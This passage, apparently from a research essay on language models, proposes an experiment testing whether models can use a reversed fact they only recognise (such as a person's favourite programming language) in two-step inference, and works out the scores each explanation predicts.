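None of these experiments tests whether a model can use a fact in a second step of inference when it recognises the fact but can't recall it. Balesni and colleagues' mixture of invented and real facts offers a practical way to test this. One group of models would learn "Kevin's favourite programming language is Python", and another "Python is Kevin's favourite programming language". Both groups would then answer "Who created Kevin's favourite programming language?" without multiple-choice options or chain-of-thought reasoning.

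For the second group, getting from Kevin to Python is the reversed direction. Researchers would first confirm that these models can pick Python from a list of languages but can't name it in answer to an open question. The two-step question has no list, so the models can't use forward recall from the options. Its answer is Guido van Rossum, so they also don't have to write the word they can't produce. The data would need many people with different favourite languages, so that a model couldn't score well by always guessing the most popular one.

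The two explanations predict different scores. Suppose the models recognise 60% of the reversed facts after correcting for guessing, and the first group answers 80% of the two-step questions. If recognition depends on a reverse association that the model can also use for inference, the second group should answer about 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%. If recognition depends on seeing the answer among the options, the second group should do no better than guessing.
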